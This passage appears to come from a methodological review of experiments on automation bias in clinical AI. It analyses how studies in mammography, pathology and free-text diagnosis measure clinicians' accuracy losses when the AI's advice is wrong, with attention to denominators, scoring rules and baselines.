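The denominators appear to include every altered case, even those the radiologist would have got wrong alone. Six radiologists each reading 60 altered cases (30% of 200 mammograms) makes 360 readings, exactly 180 for each order, so readings that began with a mistake cannot have been excluded. The 33.9% is therefore lower than the switch rate, which counts only initially correct answers. If the radiologists' first ratings were right on 80% of the 180 cases, the switch rate would be 61 in 144, or 42%.

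The 36.1% has the opposite problem, since it may include radiologists who would have chosen the same wrong category without AI. Such accidental agreement is common on ordered scales because most errors fall on a neighbouring category, which is where the researchers put the wrong suggestion. The Romanian residents were one category off in 42% of their unaided ratings. If half of those errors went in the direction the AI suggested, 21% of ratings would match the AI's wrong category even without AI. Breast radiologists are presumably more consistent than residents, so accidental agreement should be lower in the Milan study, but it is probably not negligible. The researchers had unaided readings of all the mammograms, so they could subtract it.

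The three mammography experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison:

| | Dratsch and colleagues | Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Milan study, as AuntMinnieEurope reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 27 radiologists | 92 radiologists | 6 breast radiologists |
| Wrong suggestions | 12 of 40 mammograms | 8 of 30 breasts | 60 of 200 mammograms |
| Source of the other suggestions | Researchers | Researchers | Working AI system |
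| Unaided reading | No | No | Yes |
| Published measure | Exact accuracy | Exact accuracy | Share of altered cases on which readers followed the AI |
| Result with wrong AI | 20% to 46% correct | 28% correct | 36% followed |

The results can still be compared using upper limits on accuracy. If radiologists in Milan followed the altered suggestion in 36% of cases, their exact accuracy on those cases was at most 64%. Even in the least experienced pair, who followed 41.7% of altered suggestions, it could have been up to 58%, almost three times the accuracy of the inexperienced group in Dratsch and colleagues' study. The pair may have made many other mistakes, which would narrow the difference. They had also read every mammogram alone at least a month earlier, and they had no training round of correct suggestions to build their trust.

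The experiments also had different results for heatmaps. In Milan, the share of altered suggestions that radiologists followed fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when they also saw a heatmap, whereas Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference. One possible reason is that the Milan heatmaps came from the working AI, and the researchers had altered only its suggestion. A heatmap that showed little of concern next to a raised category might have revealed the error. In the other experiment, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand. The Milan session with heatmaps also came last, so familiarity with the images could explain part of the improvement.

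### Gleason grading with AI

Experiments on Gleason grading have mostly measured how much AI helps, so there is very little evidence on accuracy losses. *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions* (Meyer, Khademi and colleagues, 2022) was designed to test whether pathologists rely on AI, but its overall result was also a gain. Its 116 participants, a mix of pathologists and students, graded 12 prostate biopsies online, some with AI recommendations and some without. They were right 87% of the time without AI and 92% with it.

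The AI in Meyer and colleagues' study was a mock-up that always gave the correct grade, according to CAP Today's *Use of artificial intelligence in clinical diagnosis* (2022). The study therefore can't show how much accuracy pathologists lose when the AI is wrong. Meyer and colleagues conclude that pathologists are willing to rely on AI regardless of its accuracy, but they never tested participants with a wrong recommendation. CAP Today also reports that the researchers recruited participants through an open Facebook group without checking their credentials.

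The result gives some indication of how much the participants trusted the recommendations. They misgraded 13% of biopsies on their own and 8% with a perfect AI, so correct advice fixed about 38% of their mistakes. If wrong advice displaced correct grades just as often, accuracy would fall by about 33 points, from 87% to 54%. That loss is probably an overestimate, because people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers and so more willing to change them. The residents who rated mammograms, for example, changed 27.0% of the ratings in which they had little confidence (2 on a scale of 5) but only 3.6% of those in which they had the most.

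Other Gleason studies report overall agreement with experts. In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, 14 observers graded 160 biopsies, and their weighted kappa rose from 0.799 to 0.872 with AI. Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues found that 20 pathologists' agreement with specialists rose from 70% to 75% with AI over 240 biopsies. Both results combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so neither shows how much accuracy pathologists lose when it is wrong. The two gains are also hard to compare, because moving a grade from three steps off to one step off raises weighted kappa but not exact agreement.

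The evidence gap extends beyond prostate cancer. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a 2026 test of software for grading prostate biopsies, calls automation bias in pathology an "incompletely characterised risk". Rosbach and colleagues, also publishing in 2026, knew of no earlier pathology study of automation bias or anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

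### When the answer is a number

In Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment, experts could give the share of tumour cells as any percentage from 0 to 100, a scale with many more steps than BI-RADS. Laboratories need this number before genetic tests because a sample with too few tumour cells can produce a false negative. The AI was a real cell-counting system that was highly accurate on about half of the 20 patches and substantially wrong on the rest.

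Such estimates can't be expected to match exactly, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 readings with AI, an expert who had been on the right side without AI moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. This is the 7% automation bias rate they report. In another 29, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one.

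The 7% is a share of all readings with AI, including those where the AI was right, so it is neither a switch rate nor an accuracy loss. If the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for a quarter of the patches, it was wrong in 140 readings. If the experts had started out right on 100 of those, the switch rate would be 38%. Rosbach and colleagues note that their figure is close to the 6% to 11% that a review found in other specialties, but such a rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

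The estimates also allow a direct measure of influence that does not need a cutoff. Weight of advice is the share of the distance between a person's own estimate and the AI's that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

A value of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure bounded between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. A regression gave similar weights, 0.55 for the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The experts gave less weight to the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, but they still moved towards it.

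Averaging the expert's estimate with the AI's is sensible when the two are about equally accurate, but it has odd effects on accuracy measured with a cutoff. In each invented example below, the expert's first estimate is exactly right, and the final estimate gives that one 55% weight and the AI's 45%.

| True share and first estimate | AI's estimate | Final estimate | Size of error | Scored against the 25% cutoff |
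|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 30% | 25.6% | 3.6 points | Wrong |
| 35% | 10% | 23.8% | 11.2 points | Wrong |
| 80% | 40% | 62% | 18 points | Correct |

This scoring rule counts the smallest error as a full mistake and the largest as correct. The last row isn't a wrong-AI case under this rule, because 40% is on the right side of the cutoff. A researcher who chose patches with true values close to 25% would find much more automation bias than one who chose patches close to 80%, even if the experts gave the AI the same weight every time. The same happens on BI-RADS with cases close to the biopsy line.

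In the actual experiment, the mistakes that counted as automation bias were an average of 23.6 points from the true percentage, compared with about 12 for all readings with AI, so they were not mostly near misses.

Half of the patches came with a 10-second countdown, and its apparent effect depended on the scoring method. The experts followed the AI across the cutoff to the wrong side in 19 of 280 readings with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But their average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and the weight they gave the AI's estimate across all readings rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to be sure that the errors grew, but the increase in weight is based on all 560 readings.

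## Free-text diagnosis

When physicians write a diagnosis in their own words, researchers can't list every possible answer before the experiment starts, as they can when a pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour cells. Someone has to judge whether each answer is right, so the measured accuracy loss depends partly on the marking instructions.

### Why an open question has no fixed chance level

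A free-text question has no fixed number of options from which to calculate the accuracy of random guessing. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed physicians 364 images of 46 skin diseases and asked them to type up to three possible diagnoses for each, most likely first. As they typed, the website suggested matching names from a list of 445. A random guess would be right 2.2% of the time among the 46 diseases and 0.2% of the time among the 445 names. The physicians did not know which diseases to expect, so Groh and colleagues put the accuracy of random guessing near 0%.

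Physicians do not guess evenly, though, because some diagnoses come to mind much more readily than others. Atopic dermatitis, the common form of eczema, made up 14% of the leading diagnoses but appeared in only 8.5% of the images. Even if the physicians had recognised every case, they must also have named it on about 6% of the images that showed something else. An AI system that wrongly suggested atopic dermatitis would therefore have matched at least 6% of their answers by chance, on average, compared with the 0.2% expected if they guessed evenly.

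Another chance level is the score from always naming the most common disease in the set, though no participant could have known to do this. That disease was cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells in the skin, with 48 images. Typing it for every image would have scored 13%, almost the same as the 14% that primary-care physicians achieved with their leading diagnosis.

Measured accuracy also depends on the marker's judgement. The physicians in Groh and colleagues' study typed 2,348 different text strings. The researchers accepted misspellings such as "luchen planus" for lichen planus. For cutaneous T-cell lymphoma they accepted the name of its main subtype, the single word "lymphoma" and even "malignant skin cancer", which a stricter marker might have refused. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary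 Care Consultations*, told their markers to accept a broader category only if a primary care doctor could not have identified the exact subtype.

Lenient marking raises unaided accuracy, but it may also count some of the AI's near misses as correct, which removes them from the wrong-AI cases. Markers must also judge whether two wrong answers are the same, a problem that never arises with a fixed list. If the AI wrongly suggests influenza and the physician writes "viral infection", the markers have to decide whether the physician followed the advice.

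### Three ways to mark the same answer

Researchers commonly score free-text diagnoses in one of three ways. Top-1 accuracy counts only the diagnosis the physician considers most likely. Top-3 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of up to three. A rubric gives partial credit for the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, used a detailed rubric to compare physicians who had a chatbot with physicians who had only their usual reference sources. Each physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The marks were as follows:

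- up to 1 point for each plausible diagnosis (3 in total)
- up to 2 points for the findings in favour of each diagnosis and up to 2 for the findings against it (12 in total)
- 2 points for the best final diagnosis, or 1 for a plausible or insufficiently specific one
- up to 2 points for the next steps

If graders scored the next steps together out of 2, the maximum score is 19 points, and the final diagnosis accounts for only 2 of them. An incorrect diagnosis earned no points, but graders did not penalise sound reasoning about it.

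Suppose a patient has a blood clot in the lung (a pulmonary embolism) and the AI wrongly suggests pneumonia. The table shows one physician's answer without AI and two ways the advice might change it.

| Answer, likeliest diagnosis first | Top-1 | Top-3 | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI: embolism, pneumonia, heart failure | Correct | Correct | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| With AI: pneumonia, embolism, heart failure | Wrong | Correct | 16 of 19 (84%) |
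| With AI: pneumonia, heart failure, bronchitis | Wrong | Wrong | 14 of 19 (74%) |

In the second row, the physician has only swapped the first two diagnoses. Top-1 accuracy falls by 100 points, top-3 accuracy does not fall, and the rubric score falls by 5 points because pneumonia is still a plausible final diagnosis. In the third row, the embolism is missing from the list, and the physician loses one mark for an implausible diagnosis and another for not ordering the scan that would find the clot. Top-1 and top-3 accuracy both fall by 100 points, but the rubric score falls by only 15 or 16 because most of the reasoning about the other diagnoses still earns marks.

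The best rule depends on what happens next. A physician who still lists the embolism second will probably order the right scan, which is why Cusacovich and colleagues chose top-3 accuracy as their main measure. In an emergency, where treatment starts before any scan, the order of the list could matter a great deal.

Rubric scoring also depends more on the marker's judgment. Graders in Goh and colleagues' trial had a weighted kappa of 0.66, while markers in Cusacovich and colleagues' trial, who only had to judge whether each diagnosis was correct, reached a kappa of about 0.90. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a study protocol, notes that each study so far has used its own rubric. The same score may therefore reflect quite different things in different trials. The meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large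 language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled accuracy and rubric scores separately, which left only two studies for each.

Scoring rules may differ between groups within a single study. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports top-5 accuracy for the physicians in a radiology experiment who received a list of possible diagnoses. Their top-1 accuracy was lower, at 65%.

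### One trial with two losses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a chatbot trial that used both a rubric and top-1 accuracy. The 44 participants, all physicians registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which for half the participants contained planted errors in three of the six vignettes.

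| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Top-1 accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

After adjustment, the same errors lowered the same physicians' scores by 14.0 points on the rubric and 18.3 points on the other measure. The loss was smaller on the rubric, as we would expect from the invented example, because a physician who adopts a wrong leading diagnosis can still earn marks for the evidence and the next steps.

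Both figures are averages over all six vignettes, although the advice was wrong in only three. When the two groups do equally well on the unaltered vignettes,

average gap = share of vignettes with errors × gap on those vignettes.

Half of the vignettes contained errors, so the gap on those vignettes is twice the published average, or 28 points on the rubric and about 37 points in top-1 accuracy. If the researchers had planted an error in only one vignette, the same physician behavior would have produced an average rubric gap of less than 5 points.

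Doubling the average assumes that the planted errors did not affect the other three vignettes. Physicians who noticed an error may have become more suspicious of the correct advice and scored lower on those vignettes too. If so, the gap on the flawed vignettes was smaller than 28 points. Rubric scores varied more in the group that received errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7, which would fit a mixture of answers that the errors ruined and answers that they did not affect.

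According to NEJM Clinician, about 30% of physicians never consulted the advice, which further reduces the average loss. If the errors affected only those who did consult it, the rubric gap among them on the flawed vignettes would be about 40 points. This estimate is rough because physicians who chose to consult the chatbot may have been less sure of their own answers than those who did not.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also dilutes the effect of wrong output by averaging scores over flawed and correct recommendations. Its 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six vignettes. Half of the physicians also saw a note on the chatbot's accuracy in benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher on the rubric than the other half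 (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues helped only on the flawed vignettes, the benefit there was about 15 points, but green lights on correct recommendations could also have helped.

### Shared error in simulated consultations

Cusacovich and colleagues measured how often doctors reach the AI's wrong diagnosis without having seen it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, using 40 cases chosen for difficulty. A separate AI system listened and produced a running list of likely diagnoses. The doctor could see the list in 140 randomly selected consultations but not in the other 120, where the system still produced it. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

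Across all consultations, including those where the AI was right, doctors were more accurate with the list visible, but only the gain in top-3 accuracy was statistically significant. Top-3 accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, an adjusted gain of 12.3 points (P = .01). Top-1 accuracy rose from 50.8% to 56.4%, an adjusted gain of 9.2 points (P = .08).

The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations where the doctor could see its list and 47 where the list was hidden. The doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of the 51 (56.9%) and 19 of the 47 (40.4%). The 40.4% can't come from automation bias, because those doctors saw no suggestion. Cusacovich and colleagues call this rate error concordance, and it is the free-text counterpart of a chance level.

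Doctors and AI systems reach the same wrong diagnosis because they draw on similar evidence. Random guesses among hundreds of possible diagnoses would almost never match. Some illnesses closely resemble a more common one, so both may choose the common one. The AI in this trial also had no access to the case file and received only the information the doctor got from the patient. If a doctor never asked about a recent long flight, the AI would also have lacked that clue to a blood clot.

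The 56.9% agreement with wrong advice overstates how often doctors gave in to it, because agreement was about 70% as high when the advice was hidden. The adjusted difference between the groups was 17.0 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to +36.8, P = .09), which is consistent with anything from no influence to a very large one.

The baseline is also imperfect because it comes from different consultations. When the system was visible, it suggested questions for the doctor to ask, which could change what the patient revealed and therefore which mistakes the AI made.

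These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy, but accuracy can be estimated from the published counts. With the list visible, 79 first diagnoses were correct, and 73 agreed with a correct suggestion. If every correct diagnosis counted as agreement when the AI was right, the other 6 came from consultations where it was wrong. With the list hidden, the same calculation gives 61 − 47 = 14 correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong.

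| First diagnosis when the AI was wrong | List hidden (47) | List visible (51) |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong diagnosis as the AI | 19 (40%) | 29 (57%) |
| Correct | 14 (30%) | 6 (12%) |
| Wrong in some other way | 14 (30%) | 16 (31%) |

On this estimate, top-1 accuracy was 18 points lower when doctors could see the wrong suggestion. The extra agreement with that suggestion seems to have come almost entirely at the expense of correct diagnoses, since the share of other wrong answers barely changed. By contrast, the guessing model predicts that in free text, wrong advice mostly replaces answers that would have been wrong anyway. However, the estimate is based on 14 correct diagnoses in one group and 6 in the other, and it does not adjust for differences between doctors or cases.

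The hidden-list results also show that the assumption of evenly spread errors fits poorly here. By the counts above, 19 of the 33 wrong first diagnoses made with a hidden list (58%) were the same mistake the AI made.

### Typed diagnoses of skin disease

In Groh and colleagues' experiment, physicians gave their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's suggestion. They could then ignore the suggestion, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis. Half of the participants saw suggestions from a neural network that was 47% accurate on the images. The other half saw suggestions from the same network after the researchers had corrected many of its mistakes, raising its accuracy to 84%.

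When the AI's suggestion was wrong, top-1 accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points among both dermatologists and primary-care physicians, and neither fall was statistically significant. Physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with the wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. But when all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the AI's wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis in 10% of cases and primary-care physicians did so in 14%.

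This is close to what the guessing model predicts for free text, where physicians take wrong advice mainly when they would have been wrong anyway. But the physicians also had few correct answers to lose. On the eight diseases that made up most of the test, top-1 accuracy without AI was 27% for dermatologists and 13% for primary-care physicians. If they did about as well on the images that the AI got wrong, a 1.2-point fall would mean that dermatologists lost 4% of their correct answers and primary-care physicians lost 9%.

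Several features of the experiment probably made wrong suggestions easier to resist. Participants learned the correct diagnosis after every image, so they could see how often the AI was wrong. The network could name only eight diseases and classed everything else as "other". For images classed as "other", the website randomly suggested one of the less common diseases in the test, which must often have looked implausible.

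Top-1 accuracy also depended on page layout. When the button for replacing the leading diagnosis was at the bottom instead of the top, physicians pressed it 9 percentage points less often and added the suggestion to their list correspondingly more often. Top-1 accuracy with AI was then 12 points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary-care physicians, because they more often left a correct suggestion further down the list.

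Groh and colleagues' top-4 accuracy counted the physician's three original diagnoses plus the AI's suggestion, if the physician added it. A wrong suggestion cannot lower this score, because it only lengthens the list, so relying on top-4 accuracy would have hidden any harm from wrong suggestions. Over all images, the average number of incorrect diagnoses per answer rose from 1.40 to 1.58 among dermatologists and from 1.55 to 1.72 among primary-care physicians, and each additional one might lead to an unnecessary test.

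A multiple-choice experiment in the same specialty found a much larger loss. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 responses. The physicians were right on 48 of these before seeing the AI's answer and 31 afterwards, an accuracy loss of 18.5 percentage points.

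The answer format may explain part of the difference, since physicians answer fewer open questions correctly to begin with and so have less accuracy to lose. It is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1.2 and 18.5 points, though, because Chanda and colleagues' AI backed its answers with citations and was right far more often than the weaker of the two AIs in Groh and colleagues' experiment.

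Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

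## Written vignettes, planted errors and real AI errors

Besides the answer format and scoring rule, researchers who test clinicians with wrong AI output make three decisions that affect the accuracy loss. They choose whether clinicians see a written summary of the patient or the images themselves, whether the AI's errors are planted or natural, and what they compare the aided reading with. The experiments in earlier sections combine these choices in different ways:

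| Experiment | What clinicians saw | AI errors | Comparison for the accuracy with wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Vignettes with chest radiographs | Planted | Other vignettes that the same clinicians read unaided |
| Chatbot trial with AI-trained physicians | Vignettes | Planted | Another group that received error-free advice |
| *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* | Vignettes | Natural | Another group that read the same vignettes unaided |
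| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms | Planted | Other mammograms with right suggestions |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Chest radiographs | Planted | The same readers and images without AI |
| Taib and colleagues | Mammograms | Natural | The same readers and images without AI |

Taib and colleagues' 32-point loss and Jabbour and colleagues' 11-point loss come from experiments that differ in all three respects, so we can learn little about vignettes themselves by comparing them.

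### What a written case leaves out

Whoever writes a vignette has already done part of the diagnostic work. A radiologist looking at a mammogram must notice a small mass and then decide what it means. A vignette that mentions an irregular 8 mm mass tests only the second step, because the reader can hardly overlook the mass.

Suppose that radiologists notice 80% of tumours on images and correctly interpret 90% of those they notice. Their unaided accuracy is then 72%, and it would be 90% on vignettes that describe every tumour. Wrong AI output could interfere with either step:

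| Effect of the wrong AI output | Loss on images | Loss on vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Readers notice 60% of tumours instead of 80% | 18 points | 0 points |
| Readers correctly interpret 70% instead of 90% | 16 points | 20 points |
| Both | 30 points | 20 points |

A vignette study therefore misses any harm from less careful image searching, which the eye-tracking data from Taib and colleagues suggest is real but small. It can also overstate the harm from a wrong interpretation, because readers given written findings start with more correct answers, so their accuracy can fall further.

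Vignettes can also make diagnosis harder by leaving information out. The vignettes in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* contained only the patient's history and vital signs, although the diagnoses included pneumonia, pancreatitis and heart attacks, which doctors would normally confirm with a scan or a blood test. Physicians with so little information have more reason to rely on an AI's list.

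Some written cases require clinicians to search the text for evidence. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read the combined records of real children and decided whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation. The researchers' software underlined sentences that matched the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis. A clinician could overlook an important sentence in a long record, as a radiologist can overlook a mass, and might be more likely to do so if the software had not underlined it.

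### Respiratory failure and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues' experiment partly tests image reading, because the 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took part saw a chest radiograph in each vignette, along with the patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician worked through nine vignettes: two without AI, then six with AI, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

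According to a copy of the study's registration on trials.co, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the AI model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of three possible causes: heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). In three of the six vignettes with AI, the score for one cause was biased. Depending on the group, the model always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, or for COPD if the researchers had applied a filter to the radiograph. The scores for the other two causes came from the standard model.

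Half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps over the radiograph. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results:

| AI output | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
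| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant, although they should have exposed the bias. For patients over 80, for example, they highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Explanations also added 1.5 points with the standard model, so the 2.2-point gain may not mean that clinicians noticed the bias.

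Clinicians judged how likely each of the three causes was, and the researchers marked each judgement right or wrong against a reference label. Accuracy is the share of these judgements that were right. Each one is effectively a yes-or-no question, so guessing with even odds would score 50% and get all three right on 12.5% of vignettes. If every patient had exactly one of the three conditions, answering "no" to every question would score 67%, much closer to the clinicians' 73%. The 67% would change if some patients had two of the conditions or none.

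The registration does not state the likelihood at which a judgement counted as a "yes". If it was 50% and the correct answer was "no", a clinician who moved from 45% to 55% after seeing a biased score would go from right to wrong, while one who moved from 5% to 45% would still be right. Rosbach and colleagues' 25% cutoff for tumour cells had the same drawback.

The 11.3-point loss is an average over all three judgements, but the bias directly affected only one. If accuracy on the other two stayed at 73%, accuracy on the biased one must have fallen by about 34 points, to 39%. If the standard scores improved the other two by their usual 2.9 points, the loss on the biased one was about 40 points. These estimates assume that clinicians were equally accurate on all three causes without AI, and that a high score for heart failure did not change their view of pneumonia. Some patients over 80 have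 pneumonia, so a biased score was not necessarily wrong, and the loss on scores that were wrong may have been larger.

The AI's error rate also depends on whether one counts vignettes or scores. Half of the vignettes with AI had a biased score, but only 3 of the 18 scores each clinician saw were biased. All of those errors were false alarms, because the biased model always rated the condition as likely. As expected, most of the accuracy loss was in specificity, according to The Hospitalist.

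### Which cases the AI gets wrong

Researchers can attach a planted error to any case, including one that clinicians almost always get right. When reading alone, Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists missed the four cancers with planted errors only 2.7% of the time, so their sensitivity could fall by up to 97 points. Natural errors tend to fall on cases that are also hard for people, so accuracy has less room to drop. Taib and colleagues' readers had a specificity of only 21% on the healthy mammograms that the AI had falsely marked. Their specificity could fall by at most 21 points, but it rose by 18.

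A lung pathology trial illustrates the same problem in more detail. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was a working system, and its errors were natural. Overall accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it. The AI was wrong on 15 of the 658 cases, which makes 120 readings by the eight pathologists. Their results on those readings can be worked out from the published counts:

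| Task | Unaided accuracy, all cases | Wrong-AI readings | Of those, correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tumour start in the lung or spread there? | 79.7% | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| Is an uncertain frozen section benign or malignant? | 76.8% | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Is the cancer an adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma? | 90.1% | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| In which of five organs did the tumour start? | 78.4% | 56 | 9 | 7 |
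| All four tasks | 83.2% | 120 | 34 (28%) | 26 (22%) |

A frozen section is a slice of tissue that pathologists examine while the patient is still in surgery. On the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, the pathologists' accuracy fell from 28% without AI to 22% with it, a loss of 6.7 points. They could have lost at most 28 points, because they had already misdiagnosed most of these cases on their own.

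With planted errors on typical cases, the same pathologists might have lost far more accuracy. They replaced 12 of their 34 correct diagnoses, or 35%, with the AI's wrong one. If they switched at that rate on cases where they were 83% accurate alone, they would lose 29 percentage points. That is probably an overestimate, because pathologists are likely to be surer of their answers on easier cases and so less willing to change them.

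Real AI errors do not always fall on hard cases. On the first task, unaided clinicians were 67% accurate where the AI was wrong, not far below their usual 80%. The ear doctors in Yi and colleagues' study were also about as accurate on the five images the AI got wrong as on the rest.

Natural errors may also come with warning signs that planted errors lack. All 15 of the lung system's errors were among the 242 cases on which it was least confident. The pathologists could not see this because Guo and colleagues did not show them the system's probabilities. Jabbour and colleagues' biased model, by contrast, always gave its false alarms a high score. If clinicians pay attention to confidence scores, a planted error with a high score will mislead them more than a natural error with a moderate one.

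An AI system could also withhold the predictions it is least sure of, which is called selective prediction. In the lung trial, this could have removed all 15 errors, but it would also have removed 227 correct predictions from a group of cases where AI raised accuracy by 10 points. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested the approach on vignettes about the same three causes of respiratory failure. Although the approach helped overall, clinicians had more false negatives. The researchers assumed a mechanism that could identify potentially harmful predictions, to separate the effect of withholding from the quality of the method that decides what to withhold. A hospital would not have this mechanism, because it would need to know which predictions were wrong.

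### The denominator in the lung pathology trial

Guo and colleagues report that pathologists adopted a wrong AI output in place of their own correct diagnosis in 0.2% of readings. They also give the result as a share of the wrong-AI readings, which is much larger, and the published counts allow a third version:

| Denominator | Harmful changes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All readings with AI | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
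| Readings on which the AI was wrong | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| Readings on which the AI was wrong and the pathologist was right without it | 12 of 34 | 35% |

The first rate is the product of three numbers:

share of all readings harmed = AI error rate × unaided accuracy on wrong-AI cases × switch rate.

In the trial, this is 2.3% × 28% × 35%, or 0.2%. It is tiny mainly because the AI was rarely wrong and the pathologists were seldom right on the cases it got wrong. If the AI had been wrong on 30% of cases, as in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and nothing else had changed, the harm would have been 3% of all readings, 13 times as high.

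For deciding whether to install the software, the useful figures are the 0.2% and the 9.1% of readings in which a wrong diagnosis became right. The 35% is the better measure of how well pathologists resist wrong advice. The 0.2% is almost useless for measuring that because, even if pathologists had given up every correct answer when the AI was wrong, the AI would have harmed only 34 of 5,264 readings, or 0.6%.

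Pathologists followed wrong AI output much more often, in 93 of 120 readings (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, however, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the AI may not have caused the mistake.

Some of the 12 harmful changes might have happened without the AI. Pathologists also went from right to wrong in 20 readings where the AI was correct, presumably because people do not always make the same diagnosis twice. Among readings the unaided pathologist got right, such changes occurred in only 0.5% when the AI was correct, compared with 35% when it was wrong. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the AI's influence, because correct output probably helps an unsure pathologist keep the right diagnosis, and people tend to be less consistent on hard cases.

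### Four comparisons

Researchers compare accuracy with wrong AI output to one of four main alternatives:

- accuracy on the same cases without AI, from the same clinicians at another time or from a separate group
- the clinicians' own first answers, given just before they see the AI output
- accuracy on other cases, where the AI was right
- the accuracy of another group, who saw correct AI output

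Suppose a test has 100 equally difficult cases, and clinicians are right on 70% of them without AI. They then see AI output that is wrong on 50 cases and correct on the other 50. They are right on 50% of the cases with wrong output and 90% of those with correct output. A second group sees correct output on every case and is right on 90%.

| Compared with | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with wrong AI | Difference |
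|---|---|---|---|
| The same cases without AI | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| The clinicians' first answers | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Other cases where the AI was right | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Another group shown correct AI | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

The last two differences add the 20 points clinicians gained from correct output to the 20 points they lost from wrong output. If they had ignored every wrong output and stayed at 70%, the last two rows would still have shown a 20-point gap. The gap would also widen if the AI were more helpful when right, even if clinicians responded to its mistakes in the same way.

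If the AI's errors are natural, comparing the cases it gets wrong with the cases it gets right also includes any difference in difficulty between them. Suppose clinicians are right on only 40% of the first group alone and 30% with the wrong output, while their accuracy on the second group stays at 70% alone and 90% with the correct output. The gap in accuracy with AI is now 60 points, made up of 10 points of harm from wrong output, 20 points of benefit from correct output and 30 points of difference in difficulty.

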